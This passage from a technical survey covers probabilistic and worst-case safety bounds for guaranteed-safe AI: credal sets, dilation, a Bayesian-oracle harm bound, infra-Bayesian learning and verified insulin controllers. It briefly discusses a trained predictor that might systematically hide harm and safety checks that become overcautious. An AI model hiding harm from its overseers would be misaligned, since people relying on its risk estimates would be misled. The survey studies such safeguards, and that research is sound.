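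A classical statistician would instead report a 95% confidence bound. After N harmless trials, the bound is the probability of harm p that solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which is roughly 3/N. The table compares the methods. Its last column gives the chance that a system whose true probability of harm is just above 1 in 10,000 still passes by completing the required trials without harm.

| Method | Upper bound after 300 harmless trials | Harmless trials needed for 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a system just over the limit passes |
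|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 1 | 0.0033 | 9,999 | 37% |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 2 | 0.0066 | 19,998 | 14% |
| Classical 95% bound | 0.0099 | 29,956 | 5% |

The figures for s = 1 match those from conformal prediction. The classical bound needs the most data because it limits how often the method passes a system that it should have failed. The imprecise Dirichlet model describes the next trial under a range of priors and does not guarantee such a limit, so a regulator who wanted that guarantee would have to consider the last column when choosing s.

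One patient would take almost 55 years to provide 19,998 days of data, but a thousand patients would take only 20 days. With s = 2, meeting the stricter limit of 1 in 10,000 per year takes 7.3 million harmless days, or 20,000 patient-years.

These calculations also assume that the trials are exchangeable, but patients differ, and a low average risk can hide a patient at high risk. If one patient in a thousand has a 5% risk every day and the others have none, the average risk is 0.00005, half the limit. The health service could correctly certify the adviser for a randomly chosen patient-day while that one patient had an episode about every 20 days.

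### Sets that never learn

Modellers who want to assume as little as possible might put every prior in the set. The probability bounds would then stay at 0 and 1 after any finite number of trials. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) lists this problem, called belief inertia, as one of two famous difficulties with credal sets.

The simplest reason a credal set fails to narrow is that it contains a prior that is already certain. If the doctors had allowed any probability of carelessness from 0 to 1, the set would have included a prior that gives carelessness a probability of 1, which no record of good behaviour could lower.

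Excluding such priors doesn't solve the problem. Consider a prior that gives probability 10^−100 to "harm occurs in 0.1% of trials" and all the rest to "harm occurs in half of trials". After 300 harmless trials, the odds are still more than a billion to one in favour of the second hypothesis. Another 33 harmless trials would bring the odds to about even, but the set also contains a prior that gives the first hypothesis probability 10^−200, and others that give it even smaller probabilities.

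Stewart and Nielsen note in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that Bayesians often answer the charge that priors are subjective by pointing out that, under a few conditions, priors "wash out" in the limit. Even a prior that responds slowly to data washes out eventually, but a set that contains every prior has no slowest member, so no sample is large enough for all of them at once. A finite set does have a slowest member, and if every prior in it gives the true hypothesis some probability, the bounds narrow once there is enough data to wash out that member. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids inertia by fixing s, which limits how slowly any prior can respond to data. Its bounds start out vacuous and still narrow with data, but only because someone chose that limit.

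### Observations that widen the bounds

The other well-known difficulty is dilation, in which an observation widens the bounds. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of it in 1993.

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, out of sight, and reports only whether the two results match. Let b be the second coin's probability of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Before the report, every distribution in the set gives the fair coin a probability of 1/2 of having landed heads. The coins match if both land heads, with probability b/2, or both land tails, with probability (1 − b)/2. The total is 1/2 for every b, so

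P(fair coin landed heads | match) = (b/2) / (1/2) = b

The bounds therefore spread from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the report is "no match", the probability is 1 − b, and the bounds spread just as far. Either report links the fair coin to a coin the listener knows nothing about.

A safety monitor can have the same effect. Say a patient has a probability of exactly 0.1 of low blood sugar tonight, and a new sensor gives the right reading with probability c, whether or not the level is low:

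| What the modellers know about c | Bounds after an alarm | Bounds after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.95 | 0.069 to 0.68 | 0.0058 to 0.143 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.95 | 0.1 to 0.68 | 0.0058 to 0.1 |

A silent sensor raises the upper probability of danger in the first two rows, but it can't in the last row because the modellers know that the sensor does no worse than chance.

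Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, trace dilation to dependence. They point out that it can't occur if an event is known to be independent of what the observer is about to learn. In their view, some of the most puzzling published examples only seem to involve independent events. Although the two coins are independent of each other, the fair coin's result is independent of the report of a match only when b is exactly 1/2. Likewise, the sensor's reading is independent of the patient's blood sugar only when c is 0.5.

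Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with an older Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final choice. Pedersen and Wheeler ask whether it could be rational to pay somebody to keep such information secret. The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores other ways of updating that can narrow a credal set.

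A verifier can avoid some of the trouble by certifying a policy before the readings arrive. For a policy that ignores the sensor, the upper probability of low blood sugar tonight is 0.1, and it stays 0.1 if nobody recalculates it at midnight. A verifier that renews the certificate after each reading could find that a policy it had approved an hour earlier no longer passes. (Infra-Bayesianism has an update rule of its own that keeps the two calculations consistent.)

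More readings do not always help. The sensor sounds an alarm on a fraction 0.9 − 0.8c of nights, so a long record of alarms would reveal c and the dilation would fade. But the two coins match half the time for every value of b, so even a million reports would reveal nothing about b. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman also found dilation in the limit of large samples in some robust Bayesian models (*Divisive conditioning*, 1997).

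### What the records miss

The observations can't identify the second coin's bias, and Manski's bounds on the adviser's effect were wide for the same reason. More generally, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in his blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that even infinite observational data can fit several causal models, which may disagree about the effects of an intervention.

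A more ordinary problem is that some harm goes unrecorded. Suppose a device misses up to half of all severe episodes because they happen while the patient is asleep. After 19,998 days with no recorded episode, the upper probability of a recorded episode is 1 in 10,000, but the upper probability of an actual episode is 1 in 5,000. If nobody can put an upper limit on the share of episodes the device misses, the upper probability of an actual episode stays at 1, however many days pass without a recorded one.

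Records also lose their value when the process drifts. Let one patient's daily risk rise by up to one in a million each day, which adds less than 0.0004 over a year. The average risk over the last N days can then be about N/2 millionths lower than tomorrow's. Adding that to the imprecise Dirichlet figure gives a rough upper bound of

2/N + N/2,000,000

The bound is smallest at N = 2,000, where it is 0.002. Using records more than five and a half years old therefore makes it worse, and the best bound is still 20 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Pooling a thousand similar patients would lower the bound to about 0.00006, using only the last two months of records. People's reactions to the AI can also make old records misleading, perhaps much faster than in this example.

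### Searching for a cautious theory

The generalised Bayes rule keeps distributions even after the records have made them very implausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the records to decide which theories a safety check can ignore. They start with a possibly infinite list of theories, each of which gives a probability for every observation, and assign each theory a prior probability. They compare the list to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, so it is safer to act on the most alarming prediction from any theory the data still support.

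Their main bound works as follows:

1. Update the probability of every theory by Bayes' rule and rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Choose a small number α. Keep each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
3. For a proposed action, calculate the probability of harm under each theory kept, and take the largest.

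If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest value is at least the true probability of harm at all times and for all actions. For α between 0 and 1, the number of theories kept is always finite.

The proof bounds the chance that the true theory's probability falls too far. When the true theory generates the data, one divided by its current probability does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from by holding. The chance that such a price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior value is also at most δ. If it never falls that far, step 2 keeps the true theory.

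This argument doesn't need exchangeable data, so it covers a patient whose habits drift, as long as some theory on the list describes the drift. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent observations from one fixed distribution. After enough data, the single theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm gives an upper bound, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

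The stronger bound can take a lot of data to become useful. Suppose there are only two theories, equally probable at first. The true one rules out harm, and the other gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 per trial. A 95% guarantee requires α just below 0.025, and excluding the false theory then takes about 36,600 harmless trials. If each theory were instead a 1,000-bit computer program with a prior probability of 2^−1000, it would take about 7 million, even if the records had already eliminated every other theory.

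Some alarming theories never drop out of the set. For example, a theory might predict that the adviser is harmless until a patient first combines it with a particular new drug, and fatal from then on. The records can't count against this theory until somebody tries the combination. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) treats this as an advantage. Its agent has a prior open to every conceivable environment, so it can't rule out that something new will bring the worst possible reward from then on, and this gives it a reason to avoid novelty. But such theories may also keep the bound high wherever the AI could be most useful. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

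They also tested the bound in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. Ten unknown yes-or-no values determine the average rewards, which gives 1,024 equally probable theories. When α was close to 0, the safety check blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed about as well as a check that averaged the predictions of all the theories.

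A 95% guarantee in this game requires α below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. Bengio and colleagues found that the bound covered the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees. But when α was large, the bound usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, and most of the cases it covered were safer actions.

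### When the true theory is not on the list

The bound also depends on realisability, the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses the learner considers. An example from Bengio and colleagues, adapted here to the insulin user, shows how the bound can fail without it. Suppose the only hypotheses are "departs on 30% of days" and "departs on 70% of days", and the user in fact departs on half of all days, independently. Neither hypothesis fits better in the long run, so the learner's probabilities swing between them forever and come arbitrarily close to certainty in each. Whenever the 30% hypothesis is far enough ahead, the bound ignores the other and puts the probability of a departure at no more than 0.3, although the true probability is 0.5. A credal set with every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 would have contained the true value from the start.

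Realisability is a demanding assumption when modelling people, because each theory has to predict everything the learner observes. Dalrymple and colleagues turned to sets of behaviours partly because nobody could write and audit such a theory of a person. In an undated poster, *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen propose partial models that predict only when they are "active". A weather model, for example, would be active only when the next observation concerns the weather. They report a proof that the combined predictions become accurate whenever an accurate partial model is active. They also report a harm bound for those steps, but were still working on whether it becomes tight. The result gives no protection on other steps, so somebody still has to supply an accurate model of the dangerous part.

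*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves a related result for models that give only a lower and an upper probability for each next observation. If such a model is correct and a computer could calculate its bounds, an idealised predictor's forecasts approach the permitted intervals, even if the rest of the process follows no computable rule. The result therefore doesn't require a complete true theory of the process. However, the predictor relies on a theoretical device called a reflective oracle, and the guarantee is loose at first. If the bounds take 100 bits to describe (including the theorem's unknown constant), an average of up to about 347,000 forecasts could miss their intervals by more than 0.01.

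A safety check needs an upper bound on the probability of harm, which the theorem doesn't provide. If the correct interval for a severe episode is 0.00105 to 0.0178, a forecast of 0.002 satisfies the theorem, although the true probability could be as high as 0.0178, almost nine times the forecast.

A practical system would also have to approximate the Bayesian calculation with a neural network. Bengio worries most about plausible hypotheses that the network misses, because drawing samples from the network won't reveal them. His partial remedy is to make sure the network at least covers the theories in the scientific literature. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that if the approximation error is η and the true environment takes K bits to describe, the extra prediction error can be of order η × 2^K. For an environment of only 30 bits, η would have to be around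 one in a billion to keep that term near 1.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address a different danger in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that a certain way of training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. Their guarantee is relative to the probabilities an ideal Bayesian would assign given the training data, not to the true process. They leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. A predictor that matched the ideal perfectly could still underrate the risk that a relative gives a second injection if its data contained no sign that this could happen.

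## What does infra-Bayesianism add to ordinary credal sets?

The safety check that Bengio and colleagues proposed can fail when the true process is missing from its list of theories. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing work on infra-Bayesianism in 2020. It is meant for learners that can't avoid this problem. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it as a change to Bayesian decision theory for cases where the learner may be unable to consider the environment's exact form.

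Those cases are common because a learner is part of the world it acts in and has far less computing power than the rest of it. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of theories containing an exact description of the physical world would be too large to use. Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that "no-free-lunch" theorems also rule out starting from a prior that treats every environment as equally possible.

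The problem is worse when the environment includes other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each has a list of strategies the other might be using. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains that a strategy that learns to do well against everything on a list may not be on that list itself. So if Bob's strategy is on Alice's list, Alice's strategy may be missing from Bob's list.

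### Hypotheses that leave things out

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes some regularities and leaves the rest unspecified. Kosoy calls such a hypothesis a causal law. In its simplest form, it takes the history so far and the learner's next action, and returns a credal set for the next observation. One law for the insulin user might be "whatever has happened so far, the user departs from the advice tomorrow with probability between 0.3 and 0.7". This law holds even if the user's habits change every week, as long as the probability stays within that range.

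In the general definition in the online sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a law starts from a set of complete environments and assigns each policy a credal set over whole histories. This form can also express that an unknown quantity, such as a gene's effect, stays the same from day to day.

A robust Markov decision process already has credal sets of this kind, but the verifier knows them in advance. An infra-Bayesian learner starts with a list of candidate laws and must learn from experience which ones are true. It assumes the worst case for whatever a law leaves open.

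*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a medical example. Each month, a doctor chooses doses of several drugs for a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C. Earlier studies have shown how the probability of A depends on the doses, except for one number that differs between patients. The same is true of C, given which of A and B are present. Symptom B is poorly understood and may depend on the patient's whole history. The law therefore contains a formula for A, four formulas for C (one for each combination of A and B) and nothing about B. The doctor learns the patient's numbers from month to month and always assumes the worst about B.

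In another of Kosoy's examples, residents of a small city drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, but the split between the two may depend on the weather, the films or the traffic lights. A planner who sets the lights can learn the total and guard against the worst split.

### What the update has to remember

The generalised Bayes rule, which updates every distribution in a credal set separately, can lead people to abandon a good plan. In the sensor example from the discussion of dilation, a patient has a probability of exactly 0.1 of low blood sugar tonight, and the sensor is right with an unknown probability c between 0.4 and 0.95. Suppose that untreated low blood sugar causes a loss of 100 units, and that eating sugar prevents that loss but always causes a loss of 12 units.

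Before the reading arrives, a plan never to eat has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, whatever c is, and no other plan has a lower worst case. After an alarm, however, the probability of low blood sugar could be as high as 0.68, which gives waiting an expected loss of up to 68. After silence, the probability could be as high as 0.143, which gives waiting an expected loss of up to 14.3. Both exceed the loss of 12 from eating, so the patient eats every night, which is worse than the original plan under every distribution in the set. Decision theorists call this change of plan dynamic inconsistency.

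An infradistribution avoids it by keeping more information. It is a set of pairs, each made up of a measure and a constant. A measure is like a probability distribution, except that its total weight need not be 1. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each pair as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight and b is the constant. The expectation of a reward f is

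E(f) = min over pairs of [ λ E_μ(f) + b ]

For costs, the minimum becomes a maximum. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. (The full theory also requires the set to be closed and convex, and allows some measures with negative weights.)

When an observation arrives, the update changes each pair as follows:

1. Keep only the part of the measure that agrees with the observation.
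2. Add to b the expected reward or cost, under the old measure, of the cases that the observation has ruled out.
3. Rescale the whole set, subtracting the same number from every constant and dividing everything by the same factor. This doesn't affect which action is better.

The second step depends on what the patient would have done in the excluded cases, so the rule takes the original plan as an input. Suppose the plan was to wait and the sensor sounds an alarm. The table shows the pairs for the two extreme values of c, before rescaling. Every value in between gives costs between these two.

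| After an alarm | c = 0.4 | c = 0.95 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on low blood sugar | 0.04 | 0.095 | |
| Weight on normal blood sugar | 0.54 | 0.045 | |
| Constant, from silent nights | 6 | 0.5 | |
| Cost of waiting | 4 + 6 = 10 | 9.5 + 0.5 = 10 | 10 |
| Cost of eating | 6.96 + 6 = 12.96 | 1.68 + 0.5 = 2.18 | 12.96 |

Waiting has the lower worst case, so the patient keeps to the plan. Without the constants, the worst case would be 9.5 for waiting and 6.96 for eating, so the patient would eat. An alarm is most worrying if the sensor is accurate, but an accurate sensor also makes silent nights safe, and the constants account for this. After silence, the same calculation gives worst cases of 10 for waiting and 19.82 for eating.

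After the update, the result is no longer a credal set, because the two pairs have different total weights and different constants. If only one pair in the infradistribution matters, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, whose axioms for worst-case decisions Kosoy and Pathak cite, had already published an equivalent rule in 1993. Infra-Bayesianism combined it with a theory of learning.

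Consistency has a drawback here, because the patient waits through an alarm even though the chance of low blood sugar may be 68%. The plan minimises the average loss over all nights, not the risk on this one. A regulator who wants a risk limit that holds after every reading would have to write that limit into the specification. Better knowledge of the sensor would also help. If the developers can show that it is right at least 56% of the time, the plan with the best worst case is to eat after an alarm and wait when there is none.

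Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good plan. If the patient had planned to eat after silence, the update would lead the patient to eat after an alarm too, for a loss of 12 every night.

Dalrymple's thesis uses a simpler infra-Bayesian object, the homogeneous ultracontribution, as one of its candidates for a common framework. The ultracontribution's members are measures with a total weight of at most 1, and reducing the weights of any member gives another member. The missing weight can represent the chance that a process stops without a result, much as in the monad that Mio and colleagues describe. Because the ultracontribution has no constants, it can't record what was at stake in the cases an observation has excluded.

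### What a learner can learn, and how fast

Most of the learning results concern repeated decisions called bandit problems. In each round, the learner picks an action, nature picks a distribution from the credal set for that action, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The learner doesn't know the credal sets, only a list of hypotheses about them. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that any one action guarantees under the true hypothesis, however nature chooses. The regret over T rounds is

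R_T = T × V − (expected total reward)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward per round eventually comes close to V or exceeds it.

Kosoy proved that regret can grow as slowly as √T, up to logarithmic factors, when linear equations in the probabilities define the credal sets. The patient with three symptoms and the drivers both fit this description. But learning at this rate is slow when each round takes a month. If regret were exactly √T, with each round scored from 0 to 1, the doctor would need 10,000 months, or more than 800 years, to bring the average shortfall down to 0.01. A doctor could instead learn from many patients at once, but the law would then have to describe what they have in common.

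Appel and Kosoy improved the dependence on the number of unknown quantities and extended the theory to more general decisions. Their first example application is a household robot whose own movements follow fixed probabilities, while the people around it can be described only by sets of distributions. The method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray outside its credal set. Total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can profit forever, and the forecasts must settle close to the true hypothesis's credal set.

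A forecast inside the right set can still overstate the reward. For example, if the true law guarantees only that the reward is at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with that law even if the actual reward is always 0.8. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the forecasts overstate the reward. With 95% confidence, their bound limits the total overstatement over T rounds to about 4.1 × √T. After 10,000 rounds, this is an average of 0.041 per round. That is a meaningful limit, but it is more than 400 times a tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

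They also cover robust Markov decision processes that restart after a fixed number of steps. With H steps, S states, A actions and T restarts, the regret grows at most like H√(S³AT), again up to logarithmic factors. Suppose each restart is a new patient using the adviser for 30 days, with ten states, three actions and a total reward of at most 1 per patient. Ignoring the constants and logarithms, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until T passes 2.7 million patients, so it guarantees nothing before then. The learner might do much better in practice, but a regulator couldn't use the theorem as evidence that it would.

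*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a prediction problem in which the learner may name several possible answers. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right answer and contains nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Suppose the true hypothesis allows a patient to follow the advice or inject late tomorrow, but not to skip the injection. "Follows or injects late" is then correct, while "follows, injects late or skips" is a mistake even if the patient follows the advice. The scoring penalises predictions that are too wide, which a safety proof does only indirectly. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes over N rounds is either constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, depending on the list of hypotheses. In the last case, the learner can't do much better than making mistakes at a fixed rate.

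None of the regret bounds above came with a fast algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak, whose work ARIA partly funded, found a fast algorithm for a special case in which the rewards and constraints are linear and the actions and outcomes each fill a ball. The learner maintains a region containing the combinations of action and average outcome it treats as possible. It chooses the action with the best worst case inside the region, and enlarges the region when the observed average falls outside it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a fixed factor, which limits the number of enlargements. The first version had regret of order T^(2/3), and Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with improving this to √T.

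Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. A ball might suit a few continuous measurements, but when an outcome is one item on a finite list, such as which symptoms a patient has, the possible distributions form a simplex (a triangle, for three outcomes). Even finding the best action under a known hypothesis is then NP-hard in general. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where planning is easy but learning is still hard. These are worst-case results, so a particular medical model could still be manageable.

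### What low regret says about harm

Suppose the reward is 1 on a day without a severe episode and 0 on a day with one, and that the safest policy has an upper probability of harm of 0.0178 a day. If a learner's regret is at most √T, the expected number of episodes in T days is at most 0.0178 × T + √T:

| Days of use | Safest policy, worst case | Learner, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 365 | 6.5 | 25.6 |
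| 10,000 | 178 | 278 |
| 1,000,000 | 17,800 | 18,800 |

The learner eventually performs almost as well as the benchmark, but the benchmark may itself be unsafe. If every available policy is dangerous in the worst case, a learner with zero regret can be just as dangerous. Even if the safest policy never caused harm, this bound would take 100 million days of use to fall to 1 in 10,000 per day.

A regret bound also limits only the total, so the harm could still be concentrated among the first patients. This is a realistic worry because these learners explore. The first version of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm begins by trying actions for which its region contains no possible outcome, then prefers actions that look good under an estimate that tends to be too optimistic. A guaranteed-safe system would have to restrict the learner to actions that a verifier had already approved.

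The bandit results assume that each round starts afresh, and the results for longer episodes assume a restart. Neither assumption holds for a patient who dies in the first week. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses "trap" for a mistake from which a learner can't recover. Regret also depends on what the reward measures. If the reward combines safety with convenience, a learner can meet the regret bound while accepting some harm in exchange for fewer alerts.

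These guarantees therefore differ in kind from a proof that P_up(H) ≤ p. They are more useful for improving a world model or policy over time than for certifying safety on the first day of use.

### Objections and experiments

Infra-Bayesian regret bounds apply only if at least one law on the list is true, so one could object that infra-Bayesianism hasn't removed the realisability assumption. A partial law is much easier to get right than a complete theory, but laws face the same trade-off between truth and usefulness as fixed credal sets. The law "anything can happen" is always true but of little use. A learner with only that law has little or no regret because its benchmark is the worst reward imaginable.

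The update can also give great weight to a description that the evidence has almost ruled out. Suppose two descriptions of a patient are possible, and the modellers assign no probabilities to them. A good first week has probability 0.9 under description A and 0.001 under description B, and a bad week always ends in harm. The week goes well, and the adviser has to choose a dose:

| Probability of harm after a good week | Under A | Under B |
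|---|---|---|
| First dose | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second dose | 0 | 0.1 |

The good week was 900 times as likely under A, so the second dose looks clearly better. Updating each distribution separately would also favour the second dose, since its worst case is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first. But the infra-Bayesian rule adds the constants for the bad week, 0.1 under A and 0.999 under B. The worst-case totals are then 0.999 for the first dose and 0.9991 for the second, so the rule selects the first. This makes sense for the original plan, because B was always the worst case and only the first dose improves it, but it is a very bad choice for a patient who has just had a good week.

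The theory can avoid this because it distinguishes two kinds of mixture. A Knightian mixture uses the expectation under the worst description, as above. A classical mixture gives each description a prior probability and averages the expectations. If A and B each had a prior probability of 1/2, the totals would be about 0.77 and 0.55, and the adviser would choose the second dose. Modellers can therefore put probabilities on the laws and use worst cases for whatever each law leaves unspecified.

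This does not have to bring back the priors that the theory was meant to avoid, because the regret bounds above hold for every hypothesis on the list without a prior over them. One could also use a set of priors. I think the more serious difficulty is that someone has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities, and in this example that decision determines the dose.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores the corners of the infradistribution, and updating adds no new ones, which keeps the calculation manageable. In one test, a slot machine has two arms whose payout probabilities can change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chooses the second, which guarantees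 an average of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm had paid better for a long time, because the law allows that to change in any round. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

A harder test included worlds in which the better-paying arm occasionally cost 1,000 units. The agent put no probability on being in such a world. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward:

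| Share of dangerous worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior (99%) | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior (1%) | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior (1%) | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's, but it had no catastrophes. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad a catastrophe is and how often worlds are dangerous, and the agent was designed for cases where nobody knows how often they are. Its regret also grew in proportion to time, unlike in the theorems.

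No infra-Bayesian model of real patients, cells or users appears to exist yet. Kosoy calls the traffic model "extremely simplistic", and the patient with three symptoms is also invented. To apply the patient model in a clinic, researchers would need the formulas linking each dose to symptoms A and C, and evidence that they hold for every patient. Infra-Bayesianism lets researchers leave symptom B unspecified, but the guarantee then depends on how much harm B can do.

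## How informative are worst-case bounds on biological processes?

The calculations so far used invented patients. Researchers have also computed bounds with established models of blood sugar and cell chemistry, and with real data from an epidemic. These bounds help to test a common complaint about guaranteed safe AI. In a comment under Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one participant in the workshop behind *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible, and asks for a demonstration.

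### Automated insulin delivery

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control program that uses the sensor's readings to set the dose. A model of it can therefore leave out whether the patient follows advice, which was the source of most of the worst-case risk in the insulin example. The patient's body and meals are still uncertain.

In the 2010s, Sriram Sankaranarayanan, Fraser Cameron and colleagues searched simulations for meals and sensor errors that would make such a program fail, but a search like this can't prove safety. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) offers a statistical guarantee, with an error rate of 5%, for a simulated adolescent who eats two to five meals a day. Each meal has an uncertain time and size, so five meals give ten unknowns. Such a guarantee may still not cover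 a rare and dangerous combination of these unknowns.

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proves a worst-case bound on blood sugar. Its model of the body tracks blood sugar, insulin in the blood, and the delayed effect of that insulin on blood sugar. Four numbers that differ between patients, such as how quickly the body clears insulin, may lie anywhere within known ranges. Meals may come without warning, as long as they never add sugar faster than a fixed rate. If six conditions hold, blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL (about 3.9 to 10 mmol/L) at all times, for every patient whose numbers fall within those ranges. The bound is highly informative because doctors aim to keep blood sugar between these same limits.

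In the proof, the controller commands enough insulin action at the upper limit of 180 to outweigh the largest permitted meal, so blood sugar must be falling there. At the lower limit of 70, the controller commands no insulin, and blood sugar must be rising. Blood sugar therefore can't cross either limit. The bound doesn't weaken with time because the proof doesn't add up daily probabilities of crossing a limit.

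The lower limit is harder to guarantee because a pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Suppose a patient's normal blood sugar is 80 mg/dL and it drops to 70. With the average values that Singh and colleagues use, the body then raises it by 0.028 × 10 = 0.28 mg/dL a minute. Leftover insulin action of strength X lowers it by 70X a minute, so X must be below 0.004 to keep blood sugar from falling further. If this patient's body recovers 30% more slowly than average, X must be below 0.0028. Covering a wider range of patients thus makes the proof's conditions harder to meet, and if they aren't met, the proof gives no bound rather than one wider than 70 to 180 mg/dL.

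The conditions also limit how fast blood sugar can rise after a meal. Insulin action fades by 2.5% a minute, so at a strength of 0.004 it falls by 0.0001 each minute, and the controller's target for it may not change faster than that. In one simulation, a lunch with 70 g of carbohydrate raised blood sugar to about 167 mg/dL. In this model, such a meal must add at least 2.4 mg/dL a minute at the peak. To keep blood sugar below the upper limit, the target then has to rise by at least 0.013 as blood sugar goes from 125 to 180, which takes over two hours at the permitted speed. For meals this large, the theorem therefore applies only when blood sugar rises slowly. The simulations can't show whether the conditions hold, because blood sugar may stay in range even when they don't.

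Another weakness is the proof's assumption that the controller's error in estimating the body's state from sensor readings never exceeds three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, about 0.27% of them are larger, which is about five a week on average with a reading every five minutes.

Singh and colleagues also tested the controller on simulated patients:

| Test | Simulated patients | Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL |
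|---|---|---|
| Same model, with varied bodies and meals | 100 | 100% |
| Same model, with insulin three times as effective | 1 | 100% |
| More detailed model, no meals | 6 | 99.65% |
| More detailed model, three meals a day | 6 | 93.4% |

The patients in the first row were drawn at random, with three of the body's parameters up to 30% above or below average. With no failures among 100 patients, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), so this test is much weaker than the theorem.

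The last two rows matter more because they use a more realistic simulator, which tracks 13 quantities instead of three and which researchers accept as a standard test for an artificial pancreas. With three meals, blood sugar was above 180 for an average of 6.6% of the time, or about 95 minutes a day. It never fell below 70 in any of the six patients. The upper limit failed in this simulator, while the lower limit, which guards against the more immediate danger, held in this small test. A doctor might be very pleased that blood sugar stayed within the limits 93.4% of the time, since the clinical target is only 70%, but any time above 180 means that the three-quantity model is not a sound over-approximation of the more detailed one.

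*GlucOS* (2024), which describes another insulin delivery system, focuses on proving properties of its software. The team translated their code into Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and found and fixed nine bugs. The paper notes that a proof about the patient has to refer to the body's true state, which nobody knows while the system is running. According to the paper, earlier methods did not fully account for differences between people. Singh and colleagues do allow for such differences, but only within a very simple model of the body.

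### Chemical reactions in cells

Some molecules are so scarce inside a cell that chance affects what happens to them. Modellers describe such systems with a continuous-time Markov chain, in which each reaction happens at random moments with an average rate. Biologists often know these rates only roughly.

Consider an invented example. A gene is off at first, switches on at rate a per hour and switches off again at rate b per hour. The probability that it is on after t hours is

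a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t))

This is largest when a is at the top of its range and b is at the bottom. If both rates have the same range, the bounds are:

| Range for each rate | On after 6 minutes | On in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.073 to 0.109 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.3 to 3 | 0.026 to 0.256 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 0.1 to 10 | 0.006 to 0.629 | 0.01 to 0.99 |

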